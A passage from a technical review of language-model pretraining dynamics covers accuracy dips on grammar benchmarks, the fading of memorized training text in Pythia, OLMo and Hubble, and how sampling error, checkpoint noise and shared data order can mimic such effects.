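has a last term designed to produce a dip. Without that term, the formula describes accuracy moving in one direction from P₀ to P∞ as the number of tokens n increases.

Liu and colleagues speculate that models first learn preferences within phrases and only later learn dependencies that span a sentence. As evidence, they examine one type of Chinese sentence in the 410-million-parameter model. The acceptable sentence means "That man will do what?" and the unacceptable one "Any man will do what?" The second is unacceptable because the Chinese word for "any" needs a context, such as a negation, that this question does not provide. They compare the two openings ("that man" and "any man"), and separately compare the rest of each sentence given its opening.

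Over the first million tokens, the model came to prefer "any man" but had no preference between the two versions of the rest of the sentence, so accuracy fell. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, its preference in the opening shifted towards "that man". At around 100 million tokens, it also began to prefer the acceptable version of the rest of the sentence, and accuracy improved.

This shows that a preference in one phrase can push accuracy below chance. But the model processes text from left to right and predicts the opening before it reaches "what", so its preference there can reflect only which opening is more common. When that preference reverses, accuracy can improve even if the model has learned nothing about questions. Only the later preference on the rest of the sentence could reflect a rule that links the two parts. The timing also differs, since this dip began within the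 first million tokens and the dips across whole phenomena came at about 100 million. This result from one sentence type in one model therefore illustrates the suggestion but doesn't explain the broader pattern.

There is better evidence from English that familiar phrases come first. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small models for 2,000 steps (about 200 million tokens) and tested them on BLiMP, the English benchmark on which the Chinese test is based. For each sentence pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. They then split the pairs by whether such a phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

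On five of the six sentence types that met the researchers' criteria, pairs with a familiar phrase reached 80% accuracy before the other pairs. When the researchers divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times, they rarely found so long a delay. However, random division does not control for word frequency, and phrases that appear in a corpus tend to contain more common words. The models may therefore have learned common words first, without treating whole phrases differently. Familiarity with a phrase also explains only why some pairs improve sooner, not why accuracy would fall.

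### Irregular curves in English

In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) classified the curves for all 67 BLiMP sentence types by shape, in six Pythia models and four very small Llama models that they trained themselves. They assigned the shapes by eye, using fitted polynomials as a guide.

| Shape | Small Llama models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then level | 33.2% | 45.8% |
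| Slow start, sudden rise, then level | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Level throughout | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Lasting decline, lasting drop after a peak, or continual swings | 27.2% | 22.4% |

Scores in Pythia may dip and recover more often than the table suggests. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used ten checkpoints for the first tenth of training (about 30 billion tokens in Pythia), so they could easily have missed an early dip such as the one in name copying.

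Some of the lasting declines probably recur across training runs. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that models with different initial parameters learn grammatical phenomena in a consistent order. Bunzeck and Zarrieß report that performance on some sentence types in that study got worse during training, consistently across initializations of two architectures.

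Repeated training text is another possible cause in small models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained for ten passes over the same 10 million tokens. Its score on Zorro, a simplified version of BLiMP, rose until the third pass and then fell, which could be overfitting. But its score on a supplement to BLiMP peaked at about 7 million tokens, before any text had been repeated.

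In one BLiMP sentence type, the acceptable sentences always contain a pronoun such as "her" where the unacceptable ones have "herself". In a large web corpus, "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself". Accuracy on this type was high and stable almost throughout training, but a model that defaulted to the more common word would do just as well. That model would score close to zero if the rarer word were the correct one.

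Bunzeck and Zarrieß also found that scores on some sentence types improve as scores on related types get worse. They suggest that the models learn features that help on one type and hurt on the other. A preference for one word over another could cause this. In "She knows that the man praised Kim", "that" is right and "who" is wrong, but without "Kim" the right word is "who". If a model increasingly prefers "that" in both sentences, its score will rise on the first and fall on the second.

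Final scores in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) fit this explanation. On longer versions of these sentences, the paper's GPT-2 model scored 97.5% where "that" was right and 23.8% where a word like "who" was right. Adding training sentences that call for a word like "who" raised the "who" score to 41.2% but reduced the "that" score to 92.4%, the lowest among the paper's eleven models. Counting an item as correct only when the model gets both versions right, as Yao and colleagues did with singular and plural subjects, would remove the benefit of such a preference.

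### A lasting decline and 30 extra examples

Renduchintala and Bhatia also tested whether missing data could explain why accuracy on one sentence type rises early and then gradually falls. An acceptable example is "It's herself who Anna admired", and an unacceptable one is "It's herself who admired Anna". A GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens finished at 36.2% accuracy. A plausible cause is that "who" is usually followed by a verb, as in "It's Anna who called", and this pattern outweighs what the model has learned about "herself". The researchers did not test that explanation directly.

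The researchers trained new models for 20 passes over 100 million tokens and replaced a small part of the text with synthetic documents containing the construction.

| Synthetic text with the construction | Sentences with the construction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | none added | 37.2% |
| 0.01% | about 30 | 72.3% |
| 0.1% | not counted | 71.3% |
| 1% | about 3,000 | 78.9% |

Synthetic text without a targeted construction gave 44.7%, and models given examples of the other constructions scored between 28.1% and 50.8%. Scores varied a lot between runs, but none of these came close to 70%. The model can clearly learn the construction, but ordinary text seems to contain too few examples to overcome the competing preference. The early rise remains unexplained because the researchers added examples only in the 100-million-token setup and compared only final scores.

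### Measurements that would separate the explanations

If accuracy dips and then recovers, the training text probably contained enough evidence for the right answer that learning it lowered the model's loss. When a decline lasts, the text may keep favoring the wrong answer. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always continues with "fonder", so a model lowers its loss by becoming more certain of that word, even if Memo Trap counts it as an error. But a decline may also be a dip that has not yet recovered, so the cause can't be identified from the shape of the curve alone. Training lasted much longer for OLMo 2 than for Pythia, which is a good reason to run the twelve tasks on OLMo 2's checkpoints.

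When a task score falls, recording the probabilities of the right and wrong answers separately shows whether the right answer lost probability or the wrong one gained more. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* records them for word forms in Pythia and Olmo 3, comparing, for example, "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop is included because "I love book" could continue correctly as "I love book clubs". Averaged over all the paper's examples, the ratio of the right form's probability to the wrong form's rose and then levelled off at about 30 to 35. Distinguishing the three explanations for a falling score takes further tests.

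| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A better solution displaces an early heuristic | Disable the components behind the wrong answer at the lowest point and again at the end | Accuracy rises at the lowest point but hardly changes at the end |
| A stronger bias outweighs a working solution | Compare prompts with and without the instruction or context that identifies the right answer | Its effect persists while the preference for the wrong answer grows faster |
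| The test rewards an early default | Remove the question, or reverse the items so that the default is wrong | The early score stays the same without the question and falls below chance on reversed items |

More than one explanation can apply to the same curve. In Memo Trap, copying a word from the prompt could produce the early score, and recall of the familiar saying could later outweigh that copying. If disabling the components that favour "fonder" in the finished Pythia 12B made the model return to "heavy", the early tendency would still be present, and the decline would not be displacement.

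## How memorized sequences fade

In Memo Trap, recalling a familiar saying leads Pythia to ignore an instruction. On ordinary text, the same kind of recall predicts the next token well, but it might not last. In the handwriting task, memorization was the slow solution and replaced reading the context. Displacement could happen in the reverse order in a language model, which might store passages word for word early in training and later predict the same text from general knowledge of language. A memorized passage could also fade through interference, in which updates from unrelated text alter the parameters that store it and no other solution replaces it.

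A common test of memorization gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and has it generate the next 32, always choosing the most probable token. The sequence is 32-extractable if the output matches the original exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) calls such a sequence recited if its continuation occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollected if it occurs five times or fewer. A standard copyright notice would probably be recited, and a sentence from an obscure blog recollected.

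The team excluded code and passages with repeating patterns, which a model can often continue without having stored them. As controls, they chose sequences that the finished model could not reproduce, some with more than five copies and some with five or fewer. They used 32 sequences of each of the four kinds and tested six sizes of Pythia, focusing on the 1B model.

### Memorization develops alongside grammar

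In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256 (about 0.5 billion tokens), and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens). By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost twice the share in the controls.

Complete extraction comes later because it requires 32 correct predictions in a row. If a model got each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about one sequence in 1,260. At 95% accuracy it would complete 19% of sequences, and at 98% it would complete 52%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows that a small loss of accuracy can look like a large loss of memory. Extraction is also fragile in practice. Eichin and colleagues took their sequences from an existing list of sequences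 each model had memorized, but 10–20% of them failed the test on the team's own hardware, probably because of small numerical differences.

Pythia's scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP first levelled off at around step 10,000, or closer to step 5,000 by another estimate in the same paper. Either way, Pythia learned basic grammar and much of its memorized text over the same period. This counts against a simple sequence of memorizing first and generalizing later. It doesn't rule out later displacement, because BLiMP covers only grammar, and a model's knowledge of facts, topics and styles may keep improving long after its grammar levels off.

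### Pressure to forget

Eichin and colleagues then examined what each training step does to a memorized passage. A step is a sum of many small updates, one from each sequence in the batch and one from weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. (Momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, adds another.) The effect of any one of these updates on the loss for a passage is

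change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the parameters. Update size is how far the update moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

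The numbers below are invented, except that an alignment of 0.35 is typical of a recited passage and its own update.

| Source of the update | Sensitivity | Update size | Alignment | Change in the passage's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the passage | 5 | 0.01 | 0.35 | −0.0175 |
| Other text that works against it | 5 | 0.02 | −0.05 | +0.0050 |
| Other text that does not affect it | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

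Four updates of the second kind would more than undo the benefit of one copy. With updates of the third kind, the benefit would last indefinitely.

In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls through most of later training. The groups differed more in how updates from other text affected them. From step 256 until the end of training, these updates worked increasingly against the recited sequences, while their alignment with recollected sequences and controls stayed close to zero. Weight decay also worked against the recited sequences. Much of this pressure was in the first four layers, and it was weaker in larger models.

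Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs many copies because training constantly erodes it, whereas recollected text survives because other updates barely affect it. But the way they chose their sequences could produce part of this difference. They took the memorized sequences from a list of those the finished model could reproduce. If other data had interfered strongly with a rare passage, the model would probably have lost it, and the passage could not have been in the sample. A passage with many copies could withstand the same interference and still be included.

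Erosion also doesn't explain why some frequent passages never become extractable. The model failed to memorize the controls with more than five copies, even though training on other data did not erode them. Perhaps a passage can erode only after the model has memorized it.

The updates are also simulated, because Pythia's public files lack the optimizer's internal state, which holds the running averages that determine the size and direction of each step. The team left out momentum, estimated the scaling of the updates from other text, and computed one artificial step per checkpoint with the chosen sequences added to the batch. As a partial check, they confirmed that these steps consistently reduced the loss on the sequences. The measures also have some predictive value. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used them together with the loss could tell memorized sequences from controls with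 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone, a difference of only eight sequences out of 128.

The experiment is therefore evidence of pressure to forget at particular moments in training. It can't show completed forgetting, because the team chose only sequences that were still memorized at the end of training.

The same problem affects a result that seems to show the opposite of fading. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that memorization in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B grew during training as the models' general predictions improved. The test used sequences that researchers had already extracted from those models, so the number memorized was almost bound to rise towards the end of training.

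### Fading relative to unseen text

To measure fading without this bias, researchers need to choose passages by when the model trained on them, whether or not it memorized them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) does this with Pythia. It defines memorization as how much training on a passage improves the model's prediction of that passage. Measuring this requires estimating how well the same model would have predicted the passage without training on it.

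They obtain the estimate with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It compares the change in loss on the trained passages with the change on held-out passages, which the model never trains on. The example below uses invented average losses per token. (Lesci and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole sequence, but the logic is the same.)

| Checkpoint | Trained passages | Held-out passages | Estimated memorization |
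|---|---|---|---|
| Just before training on the passages | 3.00 | 3.02 | none yet |
| Just after | 2.90 | 2.97 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Later | 2.60 | 2.65 | 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03 |
| End | 2.50 | 2.52 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |

The loss on the trained passages falls at every checkpoint, so the fading cannot be seen from that loss alone. By the end, however, the model predicts these passages no better than if it had never trained on them. The method assumes that, without training on these passages, the model would have improved on them as much as on the held-out ones. This assumption is plausible because the training data were shuffled at random, and it can hold even if the two groups differed in difficulty at the start.

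A model's memorization profile is the full set of estimates for every group of passages at every later checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues took 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences, and followed them through the first 95,000 steps. They used the Pythia models trained on data with near-duplicates removed, which began their second pass through the data after step 95,000.

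All groups of sequences showed some memorization at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them. This initial memorization was stronger early in training, when the learning rate was high. After that first checkpoint, memorization declined on average for about 25,000 steps (roughly 52 billion tokens) and then levelled off. Larger models memorized more and kept more of it, while the 70M model had no lasting memorization. By step 95,000, memorization was no longer statistically significant for many groups, and it was strongest for the most recent text.

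A non-significant estimate from 100 sequences doesn't prove that nothing remained, and the average did not fall to zero in the larger models. The first measurement also misses some early fading, because the model had trained on some sequences in a group up to 1,000 steps before the checkpoint.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of completed forgetting because they controlled the training data. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into a web corpus, randomly choosing which texts to insert and how often, up to 256 times. Six of their models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, received the insertions during only one half or one quarter of training.

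When passages were inserted only in the first quarter of training, earlier checkpoints had memorized them but the final model had not. Memorization of passages inserted 256 times rose, then decayed once the insertions stopped. A model that received the insertions only in the last quarter memorized more than one that received them throughout training. The inserted passages were chosen at random, so differences between them can't account for this result. The team notes, however, that its tests set only a lower limit on what a model has stored.

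### Forgetting curves for invented facts

In these experiments, the models' general improvement could have made some of the memorized text easier to predict. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by teaching models facts about fictional entities. They used another language model to write 120 descriptions of these entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, inserting the descriptions into the normal training batches.

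They divided the descriptions into three groups of 40. Each description in one group appeared in training as ten identical copies, 100 steps apart. Each one in another group appeared in ten different wordings at the same intervals, and each one in the third appeared only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for about 1,500 steps. At every step, they measured the log-probability of a key phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came directly from the description, some were paraphrases, and others required combining several statements.

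The log-probability jumped after each exposure and began to fall soon afterwards. The researchers describe the fall with retainability, R, the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. It fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

The decay constant a is the share of the gain that disappears each time t increases tenfold. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows. The table gives the decay constants for the 7B model.

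| Tokens before the experiment | Identical copies, original sentence | Identical copies, paraphrase | Reworded copies, original sentence | Reworded copies, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 170 billion | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| about 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| about 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Identical copies produced a larger gain than reworded ones, but more of that gain disappeared, and the two groups ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues conclude that duplication speeds up forgetting and suggest that this is one reason removing duplicates from training data helps models. Their other results make that conclusion less certain. In the 1B model at 500 billion tokens, the constant for original sentences was 0.24 with identical copies and 0.26 with reworded ones. In another experiment, with a constant learning rate and smaller batches,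 the constants for the two kinds of copies were very similar.

That further experiment also tested why forgetting was slower at the latest checkpoint. With the same learning rate at all three checkpoints, the constant for identical copies rose slightly, from 0.29 to 0.30 and then 0.35. The slower forgetting in the main experiment therefore came from the lower learning rate late in training, not from a greater ability of mature models to retain facts. Lesci and colleagues had proposed the same cause for the stronger memorization of recent text, since smaller steps overwrite less of what earlier steps stored.

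By extending the fitted lines, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain from identical copies at the middle checkpoint would disappear entirely after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond their data, which covered only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. If forgetting levels off, as it did on average in Pythia, part of the gain could last much longer.

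If the line does hold, a model can build on what it gained from seeing a rare fact only if it sees the fact again before that gain has disappeared. If the interval is too long, every exposure starts from nothing, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. This fits the finding that recited text needs many copies, but not the existence of recollected text, which needs few or none. The results for invented facts are averages over many passages, and the model could retain a few passages far longer than the average.

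Batch size also affected how quickly facts were forgotten. With batches one-sixteenth as large, the estimated point of complete forgetting fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. The difference in training steps was much smaller, with 25,000 for the larger batches and about 10,800 for the smaller ones. How quickly a fact fades therefore seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of training text.

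### Position in the training data

If memorized text fades, a finished model should remember recent passages better than old ones. Pythia's developers looked for this pattern when they released the model suite and did not find it. They checked whether they could extract the first 64 tokens of each training sequence from the 12B model. They then counted the extractable sequences in successive groups of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a constant rate. The fit was very close, so they concluded that a sequence's position in training has little influence on whether the model memorizes it.

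This seems to contradict the stronger memorization of recent text that Lesci and colleagues found in the same suite. They suggest that the disagreement comes from the different measures and statistical methods. Repeated text in the training data is a likely reason. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that most extractable sequences have several copies. Shuffling spreads these copies over the whole of training, so a passage that occurs at step 5,000 may occur again at step 140,000. The position of one copy is therefore weak evidence of when the model last trained on the text, and an extractable passage counts as memorized at both positions.

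The comparison with a Poisson distribution is also a weak test for a trend, because it depends on how much the counts vary and not on their order. If the average count per group rose steadily from 9 at the start of training to 11 at the end, the overall variance would be about 10.3 instead of 10, which would be hard to see in a plot of the distribution. Plotting the counts against training steps would be more informative.

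In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Kiyomaru, Sugiura and colleagues found that models from Pythia and the LLM-jp suite were less likely to memorize passages absent from the later part of training, even when those passages were frequent in the data as a whole. This result and the controlled insertions in Hubble make it likely that memorization depends partly on the time since a passage last appeared in training. The finding from Pythia's developers shows only that the position of a single copy is a poor proxy for that time.

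### Passages that return

A model may fail to reproduce a passage at one checkpoint and still have it stored. Duan and colleagues followed passages that Pythia 1B had apparently been trained on only once, using checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 20,000. They gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens. The count rose and fell for individual passages, but the average did not change over the period. The model later recalled some passages it had appeared to forget, although the team had found no further copies of them. The 7-billion-parameter Amber model behaved the same way.

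The team then tried to bring passages back artificially. They selected passages that the model could not reproduce at step 10,000 but did reproduce later, added small random numbers to every parameter of the early checkpoint, and kept the best result from 200 attempts. This recovered many of the selected passages. It did not recover passages that the model never reproduced or had not yet trained on, so the noise must have revealed information already stored in the model. The recoverable passages also had an unusually low loss, so researchers can detect them more simply by measuring loss.

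It is less certain that the model was trained on these passages only once. The team counted another passage as a copy only if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the original, and searched only the part of training under study. Their examples include the standard wording of a Creative Commons licence and an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, both of which probably occur in many documents with small variations. Training on these variations could have helped the model retain the passages.

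*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a case in which emails that a model had memorized and then apparently forgotten became extractable again, seemingly because later training data shared word sequences with them.

These results are a reason to measure fading with loss as well as extraction. They don't weaken the main evidence for fading, because Lesci and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both measured probabilities. The period Duan and colleagues studied also began at step 10,000, when most of the rapid early forgetting would already have happened for passages seen well before then.

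### Interference or displacement

The invented facts are the clearest evidence that memorized sequences can fade through interference rather than displacement. Displacement requires a second solution that predicts the same text, and a model could not infer from general knowledge that Zorgon governed Mars. Some of the key phrases may have become slightly easier to guess from the rest of the sentence, but that would have raised their probability, and it fell. The fall began almost immediately, during training on unrelated text. It was slower at lower learning rates and seemed to depend mainly on the number of updates. The forgotten biographies in Hubble also point to interference, since they include arbitrary details such as randomly chosen nationalities and long identification codes.

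Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) offer a possible mechanism in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They treat each MLP as a store of vectors that the model combines in different proportions. As pretraining went on, OLMo models came to rely mainly on a smaller set of these vectors. Later checkpoints forgot more when the team trained them further on new material, mainly biomedical abstracts. The team suggests that new knowledge repeatedly overwrites the few vectors in heavy use. Making the little-used vectors more active reduced forgetting, which supports this explanation. But the team measured forgetting with general benchmarks, so it remains to be shown that memorized passages fade for the same reason.

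For ordinary text, displacement is harder to exclude. A model that has learned how newspaper articles usually end can predict a typical ending without having memorized it. Training on such an ending would then improve its prediction very little, so the estimate of memorization would shrink even if no update had damaged the memory. In the difference-in-differences example, the estimated effect of training on the passages ends at zero, which both displacement and damage from later updates would produce.

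Even so, general knowledge cannot make most memories redundant. In Nguyen and Reddy's toy model, a penalty removed the fast solution once the slow one predicted nearly every label and so made it redundant. Even the best language models leave much of ordinary text unpredicted, so remembering a passage would still be useful, yet the memory fades. Weight decay may contribute here too, but it would be eroding a memory that is still useful.

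Memorized text fades mostly because of interference. Displacement may also contribute when a passage is predictable, but nobody has demonstrated this. The pressure that Eichin and colleagues found could come from either process, because an update from other text could oppose a memorized passage by teaching the model a more general rule or just by changing the same parameters.

To separate the two, researchers could insert training passages that mix predictable words with arbitrary details, such as a weather report with an invented station number. Interference should erode the memory of both kinds of token, while displacement should erode only the memory of the predictable words, which the model should still predict well. Researchers could also resume training from one checkpoint twice, once on other weather reports, which teach the general pattern, and once on unrelated text, with the same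 learning rate and number of steps. If the memory of the predictable words faded faster with the weather reports while the model's loss on those words stayed low, that would be evidence of displacement.

The most direct evidence would come from disabling the memory itself. Eichin and colleagues did this in the finished Pythia 1B by setting about 0.002% of the parameters outside the embeddings to zero. The model could no longer reproduce any of their memorized sequences, and the loss on the controls changed by less than 0.1. Doing the same at the peak of memorization, and again after fading, would show whether another solution had taken over. If the memory had been displaced, disabling it would raise the passage's loss at the peak but have little effect later, when the model would still predict the passage well. If interference had caused the fading, the later model would predict the passage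 worse, relative to comparable text, even without any parameters set to zero.

Such a test would need parameters specific to one passage. Eichin and colleagues selected the parameters they removed using all 64 memorized sequences together, so those parameters may not be specific to any one of them. Disabling a single attention head in the first layer also left only six of the 64 sequences extractable and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. A head with such broad effects probably helps the model recall many passages, and could keep working long after any one of them had faded.

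## Telling displacement from noise, data order and measurement artefacts

A measure that rises and then falls may reflect interference rather than displacement. Other explanations apply to almost any curve drawn from checkpoints. The score may be noisy, or a particular stretch of training text may have affected every model that trained on it. The developers may have changed the learning rate or the data, or the result may depend on which checkpoints the analysis includes.

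### Sampling error

A test with a limited number of questions gives only an estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that guesses on 1,000 two-choice questions, this is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

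A dip is usually the lowest point on a curve, and the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. Suppose a model guesses throughout training and answers a new set of 1,000 two-choice questions at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. The lowest of 154 independent scores is on average about 2.7 standard errors below the mean, so the model's lowest score would be about 46%, or 4 points below chance, even though its true accuracy never changed. Repeating this for 67 tasks, one for each sentence type in BLiMP, would produce over 10,000 scores, and the lowest would typically be about 6 points below chance.

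In practice, researchers use the same questions at every checkpoint, which makes comparisons more precise. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score alike, so only questions that change between right and wrong add noise to the difference between two scores. If 100 of 1,000 questions change, each equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the difference is √100/1,000, or 1 point. With new questions at each checkpoint, it would be 2.2 points.

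This reasoning applies to the late fall in agreement accuracy, when Pythia 1B's errors rose from 2 to 10 out of 192 pairs. If both original errors remained, eight pairs changed, all from right to wrong. A split that uneven has a probability of 0.8% if changes in either direction are equally likely. If neither original error remained, ten pairs became wrong and two became right, and the probability is 3.9%. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the fall.

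Neighbouring checkpoints also give similar answers, so the 154 scores behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the lowest score expected from noise is less extreme. If they were equivalent to only 15 independent scores, the expected lowest would be about 2.7 points below chance. But a low caused by noise would also last for several checkpoints and look like a smooth dip, so five low scores in a row are not five separate pieces of evidence.

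Questions built from templates may give a smaller effective sample than the number of questions. The 320 simple agreement sentences that He and colleagues used combine 20 nouns, each singular and plural, with eight phrases. If a model's answer depended only on the noun and its number, the effective sample would be 40 sentences, and the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 7.9 points instead of 2.8.

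The dip in the name task is too deep to be explained by sampling error. Even if the prompts were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, sampling error alone would put the lowest of 154 scores at about 37% on average, and Pythia 160M fell to 31.7%. For shallower dips, researchers can use half the questions to find the lowest-scoring checkpoint and the other half to measure its accuracy, which removes the bias from picking the lowest score. The two halves should not share nouns or names.

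### Scores that fluctuate between checkpoints

Using more questions reduces sampling error, but a model's answers also change from one checkpoint to the next. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. The 13B model's scores generally improved over training, but in eight of nine task categories (all except machine translation) they rose and fell repeatedly until the end. Answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong.

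Over the last fifth of that model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of the score was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions and 2.1 for exam questions, but only 0.5 for mathematical reasoning. Nishida and colleagues also averaged the absolute change in score between neighbouring checkpoints, and found that this average did not consistently shrink with model size. The comparison is rough because the interval between checkpoints varied, but it gives no reason to trust a dip more in a larger model.

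*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines checkpoint noise as the standard deviation of a score over a run's final checkpoints, divided by the average score. In the paper's 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science questions of ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points in the final 30 checkpoints. Thirty scores on fresh sets of 1,000 questions would typically span about 6 points, so using the same questions at every checkpoint greatly reduces the variation. A fall of one or two points can still be ordinary fluctuation. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, sampling error is low but checkpoint noise is high, so adding questions would do little to reduce the fluctuation.

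The team also trained twenty 1B models, ten that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks with noisier scores across final checkpoints varied more between these runs. Final-checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in initialization noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. A single run can therefore indicate which benchmarks are unreliable, without training more models. Final-checkpoint noise is a less certain guide to early dips, because a model changes much faster at the start of training than at the end.

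Heineman and colleagues test three remedies, all of which need care when looking for displacement. One keeps only the benchmark subtasks that separate models clearly relative to their noise, but this could discard the subtasks on which a dip occurs.

Another way to reduce noise is to average the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. This suits a slow decline, but it could flatten a short one like the name-copying dip in Pythia 160M. That dip was deepest at step 2,000, and the model was already recovering by step 3,000.

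The third is to replace accuracy with a continuous score. The team uses bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. They divide the largest gap between any two of 25 models by the checkpoint noise, and on ARC Challenge this ratio rose from 6.6 with accuracy to 44.8 with bits per byte. But bits per byte doesn't include the probability of the wrong answer. If the probability of "Mary" rose in the name task but that of "John" overtook it, bits per byte would improve while accuracy fell. The logit difference between the two names is also continuous, and it would show the error.

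Checkpoint noise can be very large. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on one test went from 81% to 0% and back within about 40 billion tokens, so a large drop is not necessarily displacement. Whether the drop lasts and recurs in other runs matters more than its size.

### Shared data order

All eight Pythia sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so a dip that appears in several of them is not independent evidence. If the batches just before step 2,000 happened to contain many passages that repeat a name, every size might favour repeated names at that step, and testing more sizes would not reveal that the text was responsible. Researchers can reconstruct the batches and look for such a pattern, but a better test is another run with different text at that point.

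PolyPythias provides such runs for models of up to 410 million parameters. The name-copying dip recurred in all nine runs tested, so it can't depend on one particular data order. If a dip occurred with only some seeds, we would need to find out whether data order or initialization was responsible, because a new seed changes both. EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, lists separate 160M variants for data order and for initialization. The data-order variants suit this purpose, but Tang and colleagues found that the initialization variants have the same initial parameters.

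Above 410 million parameters, the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text provide a second run at each size, but their training data differ from the first run's in content as well as order. Comparing the twenty models from Heineman and colleagues could separate the effects of data order from those of initialization at 1 billion parameters.

van der Wal and colleagues used the PolyPythias runs to measure how stable training is on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores improved most after step 1,000, then dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Since the pattern holds for the median of ten seeds, it is neither an accident of one run nor an effect of one data order.

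This drop in accuracy isn't necessarily displacement. Van der Wal and colleagues connect it to saturation, a problem that earlier work had found in small models. The model's final vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens to score (768 compared with about 50,000 in Pythia 160M), and late in training this mismatch can harm predictions. Saturation could lower accuracy without any new solution taking over. Repeating a run with other seeds rules out chance and data order, but not a cause that all the runs share, such as saturation.

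The team also measured how often two seeds choose the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

On two sets of science questions, κ between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and then stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models initially choose the same wrong answers. A heuristic that every run learns early would have this effect. Even later in training, runs with similar accuracy often disagree. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Studies that follow individual questions therefore need several seeds.

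The team counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs qualified, the 410M runs with loss spikes (seeds 3 and 4). This rule can miss bad runs. If two of ten runs scored equally low and the other eight had identical higher scores, each low run would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean.

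A second method supports the same classification. The team calculated statistics of each checkpoint's parameters, such as their average size, and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in one direction, but the two outliers returned to earlier states and left the usual path long before their accuracy fell. The loss of a skill in such a run may be part of more general damage, so it is weak evidence of displacement.

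### Changes of learning rate and data

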